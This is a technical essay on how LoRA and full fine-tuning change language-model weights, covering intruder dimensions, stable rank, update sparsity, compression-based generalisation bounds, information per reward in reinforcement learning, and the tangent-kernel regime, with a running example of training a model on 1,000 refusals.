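
If LoRA found the same solutions as full fine-tuning while training fewer parameters, the two methods should change a model's weights in similar ways. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared them using the singular value decomposition. They took the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values from each fine-tuned matrix and compared each one with every singular vector of the original matrix. They called a vector an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity to all the original vectors was below a chosen threshold.

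In LLaMA2-7B models fine-tuned on code or mathematics, LoRA produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never did, and mostly made small adjustments to existing directions. In the mathematics models, the intruder dimensions disappeared at rank 2,048, where LoRA has as many parameters as full fine-tuning for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

In the experiments with the much smaller RoBERTa-base, LoRA and full fine-tuning reached equivalent accuracy despite these structural differences. LoRA usually preserved more of the model's original ability to predict text, but at high learning rates, which produced many intruder dimensions, it preserved less than full fine-tuning did.

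To test whether the intruders caused this forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened them after training. In one LLaMA2-7B model, reducing the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength cut forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening pre-trained directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. Much of what LoRA had added was therefore unnecessary for the task, though it still affected the model's behaviour on other tasks.

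The absence of intruders in full fine-tuning shows that LoRA's solution is not just a compressed copy of the one that full fine-tuning finds. It doesn't prove that full fine-tuning produces high-rank updates, because an update that only strengthens one existing direction has rank 1 and creates no intruder.

The rank that a developer chooses is also a poor guide to the update that results. Rank counts every independent direction, however weak. Stable rank takes account of their strengths $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$:

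$$\operatorname{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

A matrix with one direction of strength 10 and 31 directions of strength 1 has rank 32, but its stable rank is only $(100 + 31)/100 = 1.31$. *PoLAR* (2025) reports very low stable ranks for rank-32 LoRA updates to Llama-2-7B, including one that lies almost entirely along a single direction.

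In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping raised the rank of adapters on two RoBERTa models from 1 to the full width of the layer, where LoRA no longer restricts the rank. The stable rank of the update stayed within a narrow range. Kazakov and Javat found something similar in reinforcement learning. They measured effective rank, a related measure based on entropy, which rose only from 4.7 to 18.0 when they increased the chosen rank from 8 to 256.

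So LoRA's updates stay concentrated even when the rank limit is high enough to let them spread out. The factor $\alpha/r$ in the formula may be part of the reason. According to *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023), dividing by $r$ shrinks the gradients so much at high ranks that large adapters learn no better than very small ones. The effect is not always that severe, since Thinking Machines used the same factor and found that higher ranks learned more once the data set was large enough. But Shuttleworth and colleagues also found that scaling matters. Adapters of every rank had intruder dimensions when $\alpha$ was fixed at 8, and there were fewer when $\alpha$ grew in proportion to the rank.

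Awofeso and colleagues argue that LoRA works because this concentration keeps the update small and close to the pre-trained structure. In their experiments, accuracy fell once the stable rank of the whole tuned matrix passed a threshold that differed between tasks and models. The DoRA and QuanTA results count against this as a general explanation, because those adapters spread their updates widely and still did well.

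### Few weights changed, at nearly full rank

Updates from full fine-tuning show what training does without a rank limit. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning or preference tuning, and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

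The update matrices still had, on average, 99.2% to 99.8% of the highest possible rank in the four models checked. As in the diagonal example, a change to few weights can have full rank. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two of the training runs but trained only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly the same models.

The difference between training methods seems to come largely from the data. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while preference tuning on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. If people wrote the developer's 1,000 refusals, the update would probably change far more weights than if the model wrote them.

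Later work attributes the sparsity to rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of the weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, but that about 99% of the stored values stay the same. Most models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a precision of two to three decimal digits, which rounds away any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. At the learning rate used in the paper, a typical step is about 0.000003, so this would take around 26 steps in the same direction.

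Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the measurement with a test suited to this format. The contrast remained: reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. But the sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds fewer changed weights after reinforcement learning, and that number grows as training continues. Most of the unchanged weights therefore moved too little to register.

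Rounding is only part of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that others had trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms, and found that the changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict. They also found that reinforcement learning tends to avoid the weights most closely tied to a matrix's strongest directions. TinyLoRA trains along those directions and still succeeds, so updates can work even when they differ from those that unrestricted training tends to produce.

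Rounding also weakens the evidence about rank. Suppose an update adds the same amount to all four entries of a small matrix, and the format then rounds one of the four changes away:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} \longrightarrow \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix has rank 1 and the second has rank 2. On a large matrix, the same effect can turn a low-rank change into one of nearly full rank. The 99% figures correctly describe the stored updates, but they don't show whether a few directions account for most of the change.

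### Whether training finds low rank by itself

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) took models after full reinforcement learning, kept only the strongest direction of the update to each matrix, and scaled it up to the size of the whole original update. On reasoning tests, models with these rank-1 updates averaged 99.17% of the fully trained models' scores. After supervised fine-tuning or distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs), one direction was not enough, and performance depended heavily on how many were kept.

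Cai and colleagues describe the 99% figure as a share of the improvement, but they define it as the rank-1 version's accuracy divided by the trained model's accuracy. If training raised a model's accuracy from 70% to 80% and the rank-1 version scored 79.2%, the ratio would be 99%, even though the rank-1 version had lost 8% of the improvement.

*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) gives the enlargement factor as $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F / \lVert\Delta W^{(1)}\rVert_F$, where $\Delta W$ is the update to a matrix and $\Delta W^{(1)}$ is its strongest component. This factor is the square root of the stable rank, so if the stable rank were 25, the procedure would make the strongest direction five times stronger than training had made it. The experiment therefore shows that training finds a direction that is sufficient when amplified, but the rest of the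 update may still matter. Several of the weaker directions also improved reasoning when tested alone.

*Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured the strongest direction's share without enlarging it. Under full fine-tuning, the share rose early in reinforcement learning, and it rose more under LoRA. So reinforcement learning does have some tendency towards low rank, and LoRA strengthens it.

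The evidence that low-rank solutions exist is much firmer, and comes from both the rank-1 experiments and theory. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), a review, describes a proof that in the kernel regime, full fine-tuning on $N$ examples always has a solution of rank at most about $\sqrt{N}$. For 1,000 refusals, that would be a rank of about 32, ignoring constants.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that, for many tasks of the size usual in fine-tuning, some low-rank update does as well as an unrestricted one. The further claim that training naturally finds such an update is partly right for reinforcement learning, where a few directions account for much of the effect, but the evidence is against it for supervised fine-tuning. If the developer trains on the 1,000 refusals in the ordinary supervised way, the update will be low-rank only if the developer restricts it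 to be.

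## Description length and the guarantees it gives

Low rank or a small number of free parameters limits how much an update can memorise only if the precision of its numbers is also limited. Description length accounts for both the number of parameters and their precision. It is the number of bits needed to store an update so that someone with the original model can rebuild the tuned one. If the description is short enough, a theorem guarantees that the tuned model will do nearly as well on new examples from the same source as on the training examples. The theorem holds however training found the update.

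### Why bits and not parameters

A single parameter with unlimited precision could hold any amount of information. Its digits could spell out the answer to every training question, and a program could read them off. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and a 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values. The 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained occupy 208 bits in that format, which allows at most $2^{208}$ different updates. The penalty in the theorem depends on the logarithm of that number, which is small.

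A bit count can also be much lower than a parameter count suggests. If most of an adapter's numbers are equal, a code can give their shared value a very short codeword. An update that adds the same number to every diagonal entry of a matrix has the highest possible rank, but 16 bits for the number and a short instruction describe it completely.

The original model adds nothing to the description length, because the receiver already has it. A model with 4 billion 16-bit weights takes up 64 billion bits, while the change from fine-tuning may fit into a few thousand.

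### From a code to a guarantee

The derivation begins with a single model that was not fitted to the data. Suppose its error on each example lies between 0 and 1, and $n$ examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that the probability of the model's expected error exceeding its average error on the $n$ examples by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, $t$ is 0.039, or about 4 percentage points.

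This does not cover a tuned model, because training selected it for doing well on those same examples. With enough candidates, some will do well by luck. The solution is to make the guarantee hold for every candidate at once:

1. Before seeing the data, fix a code that gives each possible update $h$ its own string of $C(h)$ bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition.
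2. Give each update the weight $2^{-C(h)}$. For any such code, the weights add up to at most 1. In the example they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.
3. Choose an overall probability of failure $\delta$, such as 5%, and allot each update the share $\delta\, 2^{-C(h)}$.
4. Set the probability in Hoeffding's inequality equal to that share and solve for $t$:

$$e^{-2nt^2} = \delta\, 2^{-C(h)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

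5. Add up the shares. Their sum is at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the inequality holds for all the updates together, including the one that training selects.

The result is the basic compression bound:

$$\text{expected error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The penalty depends mainly on the number of bits per training example. Ignoring the small term for $\delta$, the penalty reaches 1 at about 2.9 bits per example, and beyond that the bound guarantees nothing. Keeping the penalty to ten percentage points limits the description to one bit for every 35 examples, or 29 bits for the developer with 1,000 refusals.

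The guarantee from the low intrinsic dimensions that Aghajanyan and colleagues measured also depends on how many bits each parameter needs. Putting the 207 free parameters of RoBERTa-Large into the rough classical formula gave a bound of 0.24 for a task with about 3,700 examples. The compression bound gives the same figure if each parameter can be stored in three bits, meaning it can be rounded to one of eight values without hurting accuracy. At 16 bits per parameter the figure is 0.56, which is useless for a task with two possible answers.

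Arora and colleagues used compression to bound the generalisation error of deep networks in 2018. Lotfi and colleagues tightened such bounds in 2022, and the following year obtained non-vacuous ones for language model pre-training. Theirs are PAC-Bayes bounds, in which the penalty for each model depends on the probability assigned to it before seeing the data.

### A bound for reinforcement learning

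Reinforcement learning adds a second source of chance, because the reward depends on which answers the model samples as well as on which prompts are in the training set. The update changes the probabilities of those answers, so the basic derivation does not apply directly.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Yuxuan Zhu, Rohan Alur and Daniel Kang solve this with a known trick for sampling. A model gives each possible token $v$ a score $\ell_v$, and usually draws the next token at random with probabilities based on these scores. It is equivalent to add independent random noise $\xi_v$ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to every score and take the highest total:

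$$y = \arg\max_v \left(\frac{\ell_v}{\tau} + \xi_v\right),$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how varied the output is. The noise does not depend on the model, so one can imagine drawing all of it in advance. The prompt, the noise and the update then determine the answer completely, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to the prompts and to the noise in turn.

The resulting theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every update $h$ satisfies

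$$R(h) \;\ge\; \hat{R}(h) - \Delta\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2 + 2\ln C(h) + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The symbols are:

- $R(h)$: the expected reward of the tuned model on a new prompt from the same source
- $\hat{R}(h)$: its average reward on the training prompts
- $m$: the number of training prompts
- $n$: the number of answers sampled for each prompt (in the basic bound, $n$ was the number of examples)
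- $\Delta$: the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, which is 1 for answers marked right or wrong
- $C(h)$: the length of the coded update in bits
- $\delta$: the probability that the guarantee fails

The term $2\ln C(h)$ pays for marking where the code ends, and the term $1/\sqrt{n}$ covers the luck in sampling answers.

Suppose an update takes 5,000 bits, the training set has 456,285 prompts, the model answers each prompt 64 times, and the confidence is 95%. The penalty is

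$$1.125 \times \sqrt{\frac{3{,}466 + 17 + 4}{912{,}570}} \approx 0.070,$$

or 7 percentage points. If the model gets 70% of the training prompts right, it will get at least 63% right on new ones in expectation. With only 1,000 prompts, the same code has a penalty of 1.49, so even a perfect training score guarantees nothing.

Morris and colleagues trained their 208-bit update on only 7,500 problems. With 64 answers per problem, the penalty would be 11.6 points. If the model was right on 91% of the training problems, as it was on new ones, the guarantee would be about 79% accuracy on new problems. This is slightly above the 76% they reported before training, but well below the 88.2% in their other comparison.

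### Getting an update down to a few thousand bits

The theorem holds for any training method, so only the final update has to be short. Zhu, Alur and Kang rely on this in a three-stage procedure. They start each time from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights.

A teacher is first trained by reinforcement learning, using an ordinary rank-64 LoRA adapter. The adapter's description length does not matter, because the bound does not apply to the teacher.

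They then train a student to imitate the teacher. The student uses TinyLoRA, the method behind the 13-parameter result, but with 16 trained numbers in each of 249 weight matrices, or 3,984 in total. It writes its own answers, and the training signal measures how far its probabilities are from the teacher's at every token. This technique, called on-policy distillation, gives far more feedback than one score at the end of an answer. When they instead trained TinyLoRA directly with rewards, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average.

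In the last stage, quantisation, they round each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five shared values. The code lists which value each number takes, with shorter codewords for more common values. For programming and general knowledge, over 80% of the numbers fell on a single value near zero, which made those codes less than half as long as the other two. Storing the five values takes another 80 bits, and recording which of ten rounding schemes they chose takes 4 more. The random matrices inside TinyLoRA come from a seed fixed in advance, so they add no bits.

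The table shows the code lengths for the four subjects. The penalties follow from the bound at 95% confidence. They include about 2 points because the researchers measured training accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 prompts instead of all of them.

| Subject | Prompts | Code length (bits) | Bits per prompt | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.017 | 10.9 |
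| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.007 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.008 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.003 | 6.0 |

The guaranteed accuracy is therefore 6 to 11 points below the students' measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the untuned model's. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. The largest gain was on database queries, where the untuned model got about 5% right. A query counted only if the model put it between the required tags, so part of that gain may come from learning the format.

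An ordinary rank-1 LoRA student gave no useful guarantee for the 4-billion-weight model, however coarsely its numbers were rounded. With 456,285 prompts, the penalty reaches 100 points at roughly a million bits. The rank-1 adapter that Thinking Machines used on an 8-billion-weight model has 3 million parameters, so it would exceed that limit even at one bit per parameter. A rank-1 student based on a 2-billion-weight model had a slightly better guarantee, just above random guessing but below the accuracy of the same model before tuning.

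This failure does not mean that models tuned with LoRA generalise badly. The teachers were also LoRA models, and they were more accurate than the students, but their adapters were too long for the theorem to cover.

### How much the guarantee explains

Testing the finished student on unused problems would give a tighter guarantee than the compression bound. Each of Zhu, Alur and Kang's training runs took 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so it used at most 12,800 of the 456,285 mathematics problems. If they had tested the student on 4,096 problems that no run had used, it would have counted as a single model fixed in advance, and the penalty would have been about 2 points regardless of the student's length in bits.

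A compression bound has the advantage of also offering an explanation, since an update of 7,726 bits cannot hold memorised answers to hundreds of thousands of problems. But this explanation depends heavily on the problems that the run did not use. If the training set had contained only the 12,800 prompts that one run could use, the penalty for the same code would have been about 52 points. The bound is valid, but it explains less about what the model learned from its training prompts than the headline figures suggest.

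The theorem also requires the code to be independent of the training prompts, and the original model is part of the code. If the problems were in Qwen3.5-4B's pre-training data, its score on them could overstate its ability on new ones. The four collections draw on public data sets, and the researchers report no check for this overlap. The same doubt applies to the calculation for the 13-parameter update.

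The guarantee covers only prompts from the same source. For a different source, the researchers prove a bound that requires scored answers to prompts from that source, so using it amounts to testing the student there. Code length does not appear in that bound and does not predict how well a student transfers. The students trained on mathematics and on database queries have codes of almost equal length, but the mathematics student had the largest guaranteed gain of any student on a new subject. Its guarantee on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the untuned model's accuracy.

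### Theorems that count rank

Other recent theorems start from the rank of a LoRA adapter instead of the length of a code. Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters*, bound the largest gap between training and expected error over all the updates that an adapter can represent. Apart from logarithmic factors, with $q$ trained parameters and $N$ examples the gap is at most of the order of

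$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{N}}.$$

Since $q$ is proportional to the rank $r$, the bound grows with $\sqrt{r}$. It resembles the compression bound with a fixed number of bits per parameter.

The theorem assumes that one of the two LoRA matrices keeps its random starting values while the other trains, and that the trained entries stay below a fixed size. It covers a plain feed-forward network, without the attention that language models use. The constants are also large. The main term is $24\sqrt{qA/N}$, where $A$ depends on the depth of the network and the size of its weights. Even if $A$ were 1, a non-vacuous bound would require at least 576 examples per trained parameter. By contrast, fine-tuning an adapter of 3 million parameters on 1,000 examples means training 3,000 parameters per example.

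A faster rate is possible under stronger assumptions. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (Arunan J, 2026) bounds the excess risk, which is how much worse the trained model does than the best possible one. For an adapter of rank $r$ on a $d \times d$ matrix with $n$ examples, the bound is of the order of $rd/n$, again apart from a logarithmic factor. Doubling the number of examples halves this rate, whereas it reduces a bound proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ by only 29%.

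The proof assumes that the loss is bounded, the inputs are bounded, the ideal update has low rank, and the expected loss rises quadratically as the update moves away from the ideal one. Nobody has established the last two for a large language model. The rate is also of little use at realistic sizes. In the paper's example, a rank-8 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with 10,000 examples has an $rd/n$ of about 3.3, which is then multiplied by a very large constant.

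The theory also predicts that raising the rank above that of the ideal update makes plain training worse. In 168 fine-tuning runs on small language models, Arunan J found that validation loss fell and then rose as rank increased, and the rise was statistically significant in two of three settings. Thinking Machines saw no such harm in much larger models, where high-rank adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning.

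Two of the paper's theorems also conflict as stated. One puts a lower bound of order $rd/n$ on the error of every method that returns an update of rank at most $r$. The other gives such a method a rate that depends on the ideal update's rank $r^*$ and not on $r$. The two cannot both hold when $r$ is much larger than $r^*$. This conflict does not affect the upper bound, but it puts in doubt the claim that the rates match exactly.

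### A bit per attempt

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt at a problem, which helps explain why small adapters are enough for reinforcement learning. This limit follows from how the usual algorithms update the weights. They multiply the direction in weight space that would make the model's attempt more likely by the advantage, a number that measures how much better the attempt scored than others. The direction depends on the model and the attempt but not on the scoring rule, so the update carries information about the rule only through the advantage.

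Thinking Machines put this in terms of mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. If $G$ is the change to the weights from one attempt, $F$ the unknown scoring rule and $A$ the advantage, then

$$I(G; F \mid \text{history}) \le H(A),$$

where $H(A)$ is the entropy of the advantage, or how unpredictable it is. For a right-or-wrong reward this is well below one bit when the outcome is predictable: a model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts gets about 0.08 bits from each, and one that never succeeds gets none.

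A written demonstration provides much more information than a scored attempt. A language model's loss is around one bit per token on typical data, so a 500-token solution carries roughly 500 bits. Adding up the losses over a first pass through the data gives an upper limit on the bits needed to memorise it. If the developer's 1,000 refusals average 50 tokens each, the limit is about 50,000 bits, whereas scoring one attempt at each request would provide at most 1,000 bits. Thinking Machines note that a model doesn't need to memorise its data to generalise. They also note that the limit of one bit per attempt may not apply to other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as training a model to predict its surroundings.

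One prediction is that a small adapter will be enough for reinforcement learning even when the training run is large. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained without demonstrations, learned from about 5.3 million attempts. Thinking Machines calculate that these attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits of information, fewer than the number of parameters in a low-rank adapter (LoRA), and predict that LoRA could reproduce the result.

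The argument also predicts that supervised fine-tuning will need larger updates than reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues report that it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. They suggest that nothing in a written solution marks which features matter, so the model has to store both the useful steps and the incidental wording. In reinforcement learning, features that affect the reward add up over many attempts, while the others cancel out.

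The comparison does not isolate this cause, because the supervised solutions came from the data set and the attempts came from the model itself. Some of the difference may come from the source of the answers, which Mukherjee and colleagues found affects how many weights change.

Reinforcement learning often improves a model noticeably within a few dozen steps, even though each attempt supplies few bits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* compares the capacity of GPT-4's weights with the size of its training data, and estimates about 3 bits of capacity per pre-training token. A single reward after thousands of tokens supplies very little information by that standard, which can look like a weakness.

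*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay its author labels speculative, suggests that reinforcement learning can work with the few bits in a reward because they are all about success at the task, whereas most of the bits in pre-training concern details that have little to do with any particular task. Those few bits can be enough if pre-training has already brought the model close to what the task needs. On this account, reinforcement learning cannot teach a language from scratch, and it needs earlier training on similar material when a task is so unfamiliar that the model almost never succeeds.

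This argument about capacity does not give a guarantee. The rewards in Thinking Machines' mathematics experiment totalled up to 32 bits per problem, far above the 2.9 bits at which the compression bound becomes vacuous. A list of the rewards would also not be a valid code, because the receiver would need the training problems and the sampled attempts as well to rebuild the update. A guarantee requires showing separately that the final update can be encoded in few bits, as the students' codes of a few thousand bits do.

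### The same data in different models

All these codes are relative to a particular original model. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, measured how much difference the model makes. They trained LoRA adapters, compressed them to various sizes, and checked how much of the benefit of fine-tuning survived. If $L_0$ is the loss of the original model on new examples, $L_{\text{raw}}$ the loss with the full adapter, and $L_r$ the loss with the adapter compressed to $r$ bits per value, the share of the gain that survives is

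$$\text{Retain}(r) = \frac{L_0 - L_r}{L_0 - L_{\text{raw}}}.$$

For example, if fine-tuning lowers the loss from 1.0 to 0.6 and compression raises it again to 0.64, 90% of the gain survives. The behavioural rate is the smallest rate at which at least 90% survives:

$$R^* = \min\{r : \text{Retain}(r) \ge 0.9\}.$$

The researchers calculate $r$ by dividing the actual size of the compressed file, including everything needed to decode it, by the number of values in the original adapter. A better compression method might give a smaller $r$.

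A compressed adapter can be numerically close to the original and still lose the behaviour. At about one bit per value, a method designed to reproduce the weights accurately had a relative error of 0.54 but kept only 3% of the gain. Simple uniform rounding had a slightly larger error, 0.56, and kept 86%. The first method had saved bits by deleting small but important rows of the matrices.

The rate also depends on the model. David and colleagues trained seven models on the same three data sets. Labelling items in financial reports had the lowest rate in six of them, but mathematics had a lower rate in Qwen2.5-7B. The mathematics data needed 0.41 bits per value in that model and 1.03 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a closely related model with extra mathematical training. The extra training doesn't necessarily lower the rate, because the rate measures the bits needed to keep 90% of the gain from fine-tuning,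 not to reach a particular accuracy.

No property of the data alone can explain this reordering. The researchers also made artificial data sets with exactly known information content, from 4 to 512 bits, and the behavioural rates did not simply follow the number of bits. A statistic based on the original model's gradients on the training data ranked the data sets fairly well within two of the models, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.59, but failed on others.

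The rate is easier to predict after training, because it closely follows how far one can scale down the whole update before retention falls below 90%. This rule matched the rates of 42 adapters with a typical error of 0.07 bits per value, but the researchers devised it after measuring those rates.

These rates are far too high for the compression bound. The adapters for Qwen2.5-7B had about 40 million values, so at 0.41 bits per value they take more than 16 million bits, or over 500 bits for each of the 32,000 training examples. An adapter can therefore be compressed heavily without losing its benefit and still be too large for the bound to give a guarantee.

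Compression can even improve an adapter. David and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with correct final answers but worked reasoning taken from other problems. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. Compressing the adapter to about half a bit per value, without retraining, raised accuracy to 82.9%. An adapter trained on the correct reasoning scored 83.2%.

The adapter's strongest directions caused most of the harm. Keeping only the strongest direction at full precision gave 42.8%, and storing it at one bit per value gave 83.2%. Much of this improvement came because coarse rounding shrinks the direction. All the reasoning in the training data was paired with the wrong problems, so the useful part of the update is very unlikely to have taught the model how to solve problems. It more likely helped the model use abilities it already had.

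The compressed adapter also did less damage to performance on other tests. It kept 97% of the original model's accuracy on a group of harder mathematics tests, compared with 44% for the adapter trained on correct reasoning. Some of that gap is probably due to answer format. On multiple-choice questions in high-school mathematics, the model trained on correct reasoning scored 1%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had probably stopped answering with a letter.

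A shorter description is not always better. Rounding every value to one bit lowered the correctly trained adapter's score by less than a point on Qwen2.5-7B but by almost ten points on Mistral-7B. The damage in the main experiment was also deliberate, and the researchers leave open whether naturally occurring errors in training data behave the same way.

Description length therefore depends on both the data set and the model, so the developer's 1,000 refusals have no fixed length in bits. A chat model that already declines most such requests may need only a slight correction, while a base model also has to learn to answer as an assistant. The refusals may also take fewer bits than another data set in one model but more in the next.

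## The kernel regime: fine-tuning as a linear model

Description length limits how much an update can memorise, but two updates of equal length can affect entirely different inputs. For each pair of inputs, the tangent kernel gives a number that describes how training on one affects the model's output on the other. If these numbers hardly change during fine-tuning, the model is in the kernel regime, and we can calculate the outcome from the pre-trained model and the training examples without fine-tuning it.

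### How a step on one input changes another

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be a single number that a model with weights $\theta$ computes from an input $x$, such as a score for refusing over complying. The gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta)$ lists how fast this number changes with each weight. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights, the output on another input $x'$ becomes approximately

$$f(x';\theta+\Delta) \approx f(x';\theta) + \nabla f(x';\theta)\cdot\Delta.$$

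A step of gradient descent on $x$ makes the change $\Delta = -\eta\,\chi\,\nabla f(x;\theta)$. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\chi$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which is close to zero when the model already gives the right answer. Putting this into the first formula gives

$$f(x';\theta+\Delta) - f(x';\theta) \approx -\eta\,\chi\,K(x,x'), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta).$$

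$K$ is the tangent kernel. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the developer trains it to refuse a harmful request in English with a step for which $-\eta\chi = 0.01$. The weights then move by (0.03, 0.04), with these effects on three inputs:

| Input | Gradient | Kernel value with the English request | Change in refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The English request | (3, 4) | 9 + 16 = 25 | +0.25 |
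| Its French translation | (3, 0) | 9 + 0 = 9 | +0.09 |
| A harmless programming question | (4, −3) | 12 − 12 = 0 | 0 |

The step raises the French score by about a third as much as the English score, even though it used no French text. The score for the programming question doesn't change. A negative kernel value would mean that training the model to refuse one request made it less likely to refuse the other.

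The formula ignores curvature, which is how the gradient changes as the weights move. For example, suppose a model multiplies its two weights, $f = ab$, and both start at 1. If each weight rises by 0.01, the output rises by 0.0201 and the formula gives 0.02. If each rises by 1, the output rises by 3 but the formula gives 2, because it uses the starting gradient of (1, 1) even though the gradient has grown to (2, 2) by the end.

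As long as such changes stay negligible, the model behaves like

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the pre-trained weights. This is linear in the weights but not in the text: the gradients at $\theta_0$ serve as a fixed list of features, one per weight, and can depend on the input in very complicated ways. Researchers call training in this regime lazy. The alternative is feature learning, in which training changes the gradients and therefore also which inputs the model treats as similar.

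### Why a few examples can be enough

With a fixed kernel, the effects of all the training steps simply add up. The tuned model's output is the pre-trained output plus a weighted sum of kernel values with the $n$ training examples:

$$f(x') = f_0(x') + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i K(x', x_i).$$

Finding the numbers $\alpha_i$ is called kernel regression. For squared error there is a direct solution,

$$\alpha = (\mathbf{K} + \sigma I)^{-1}(y - f_0),$$

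where $\mathbf{K}$ is the table of kernel values between training examples, $y$ lists the targets and $f_0$ the pre-trained outputs. The constant $\sigma$ restrains the fit, much as stopping early would. In the two-weight model, raising the English score by exactly 1 with $\sigma = 0$ takes $\alpha = 1/25$, and the French score rises by $9/25 = 0.36$.

The eigenvectors of $\mathbf{K}$ explain why some things take few examples to learn. Each eigenvector is a pattern of changes across the training set, and its eigenvalue sets how fast gradient descent learns that pattern. Suppose the training set is 100 harmful requests in English, each with a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.9 with every other. One eigenvector raises the refusal score on all the requests together, with eigenvalue $1 + 99 \times 0.9 = 90.1$. The others each raise some scores and lower others, with eigenvalue $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$.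 The model therefore learns the shared pattern about 900 times as fast as any pattern that distinguishes one request from another.

New requests of the same kind benefit almost as much as the training requests. If the target is to raise every score by 1, then fitting $n$ requests raises the score of a new one by

$$\frac{0.9\,n}{1 + 0.9\,(n-1)},$$

which is 0.90 after one example and 0.99 after ten. Now suppose a French request has a kernel value of only 0.2 with each English one. Its score rises by 0.20 after one English example and by 0.22 after a thousand. More English data cannot close the gap, because the kernel has already fixed how much of the English lesson carries over.

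The distance the weights must move also depends on the pattern being learned. Raising all 100 scores by 1 takes a distance of about 1.05. Raising a random half by 1 and lowering the other half by 1 takes about 31.6, because that pattern lies entirely along the slow eigenvectors. A short distance, like a low intrinsic dimension, therefore distinguishes learning a shared pattern from memorising noise. But we can't use it to tell whether the model learned to refuse or to comply, because lowering all 100 scores takes the same distance as raising them.

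### What keeps a language model in this regime

The theory began with networks that start from random weights. In 2018 Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel of such a network stops changing during training as the network becomes infinitely wide. A language model has a finite width, starts from pre-trained weights, and usually trains with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient for each weight. There was some encouragement from image models, for which kernel regression at the pre-trained weights had come within 6 percentage points of fine-tuning on several tasks. Malladi and colleagues extended the theory to language models, and define kernel behaviour by two conditions:

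- **Linearisation:** each training step changes the output by about as much as the gradient just before the step predicts.
- **Fixed features:** the gradient for any input stays about the same as it was before fine-tuning.

Any smooth network meets the linearisation condition if the steps are small enough. The demanding condition is fixed features.

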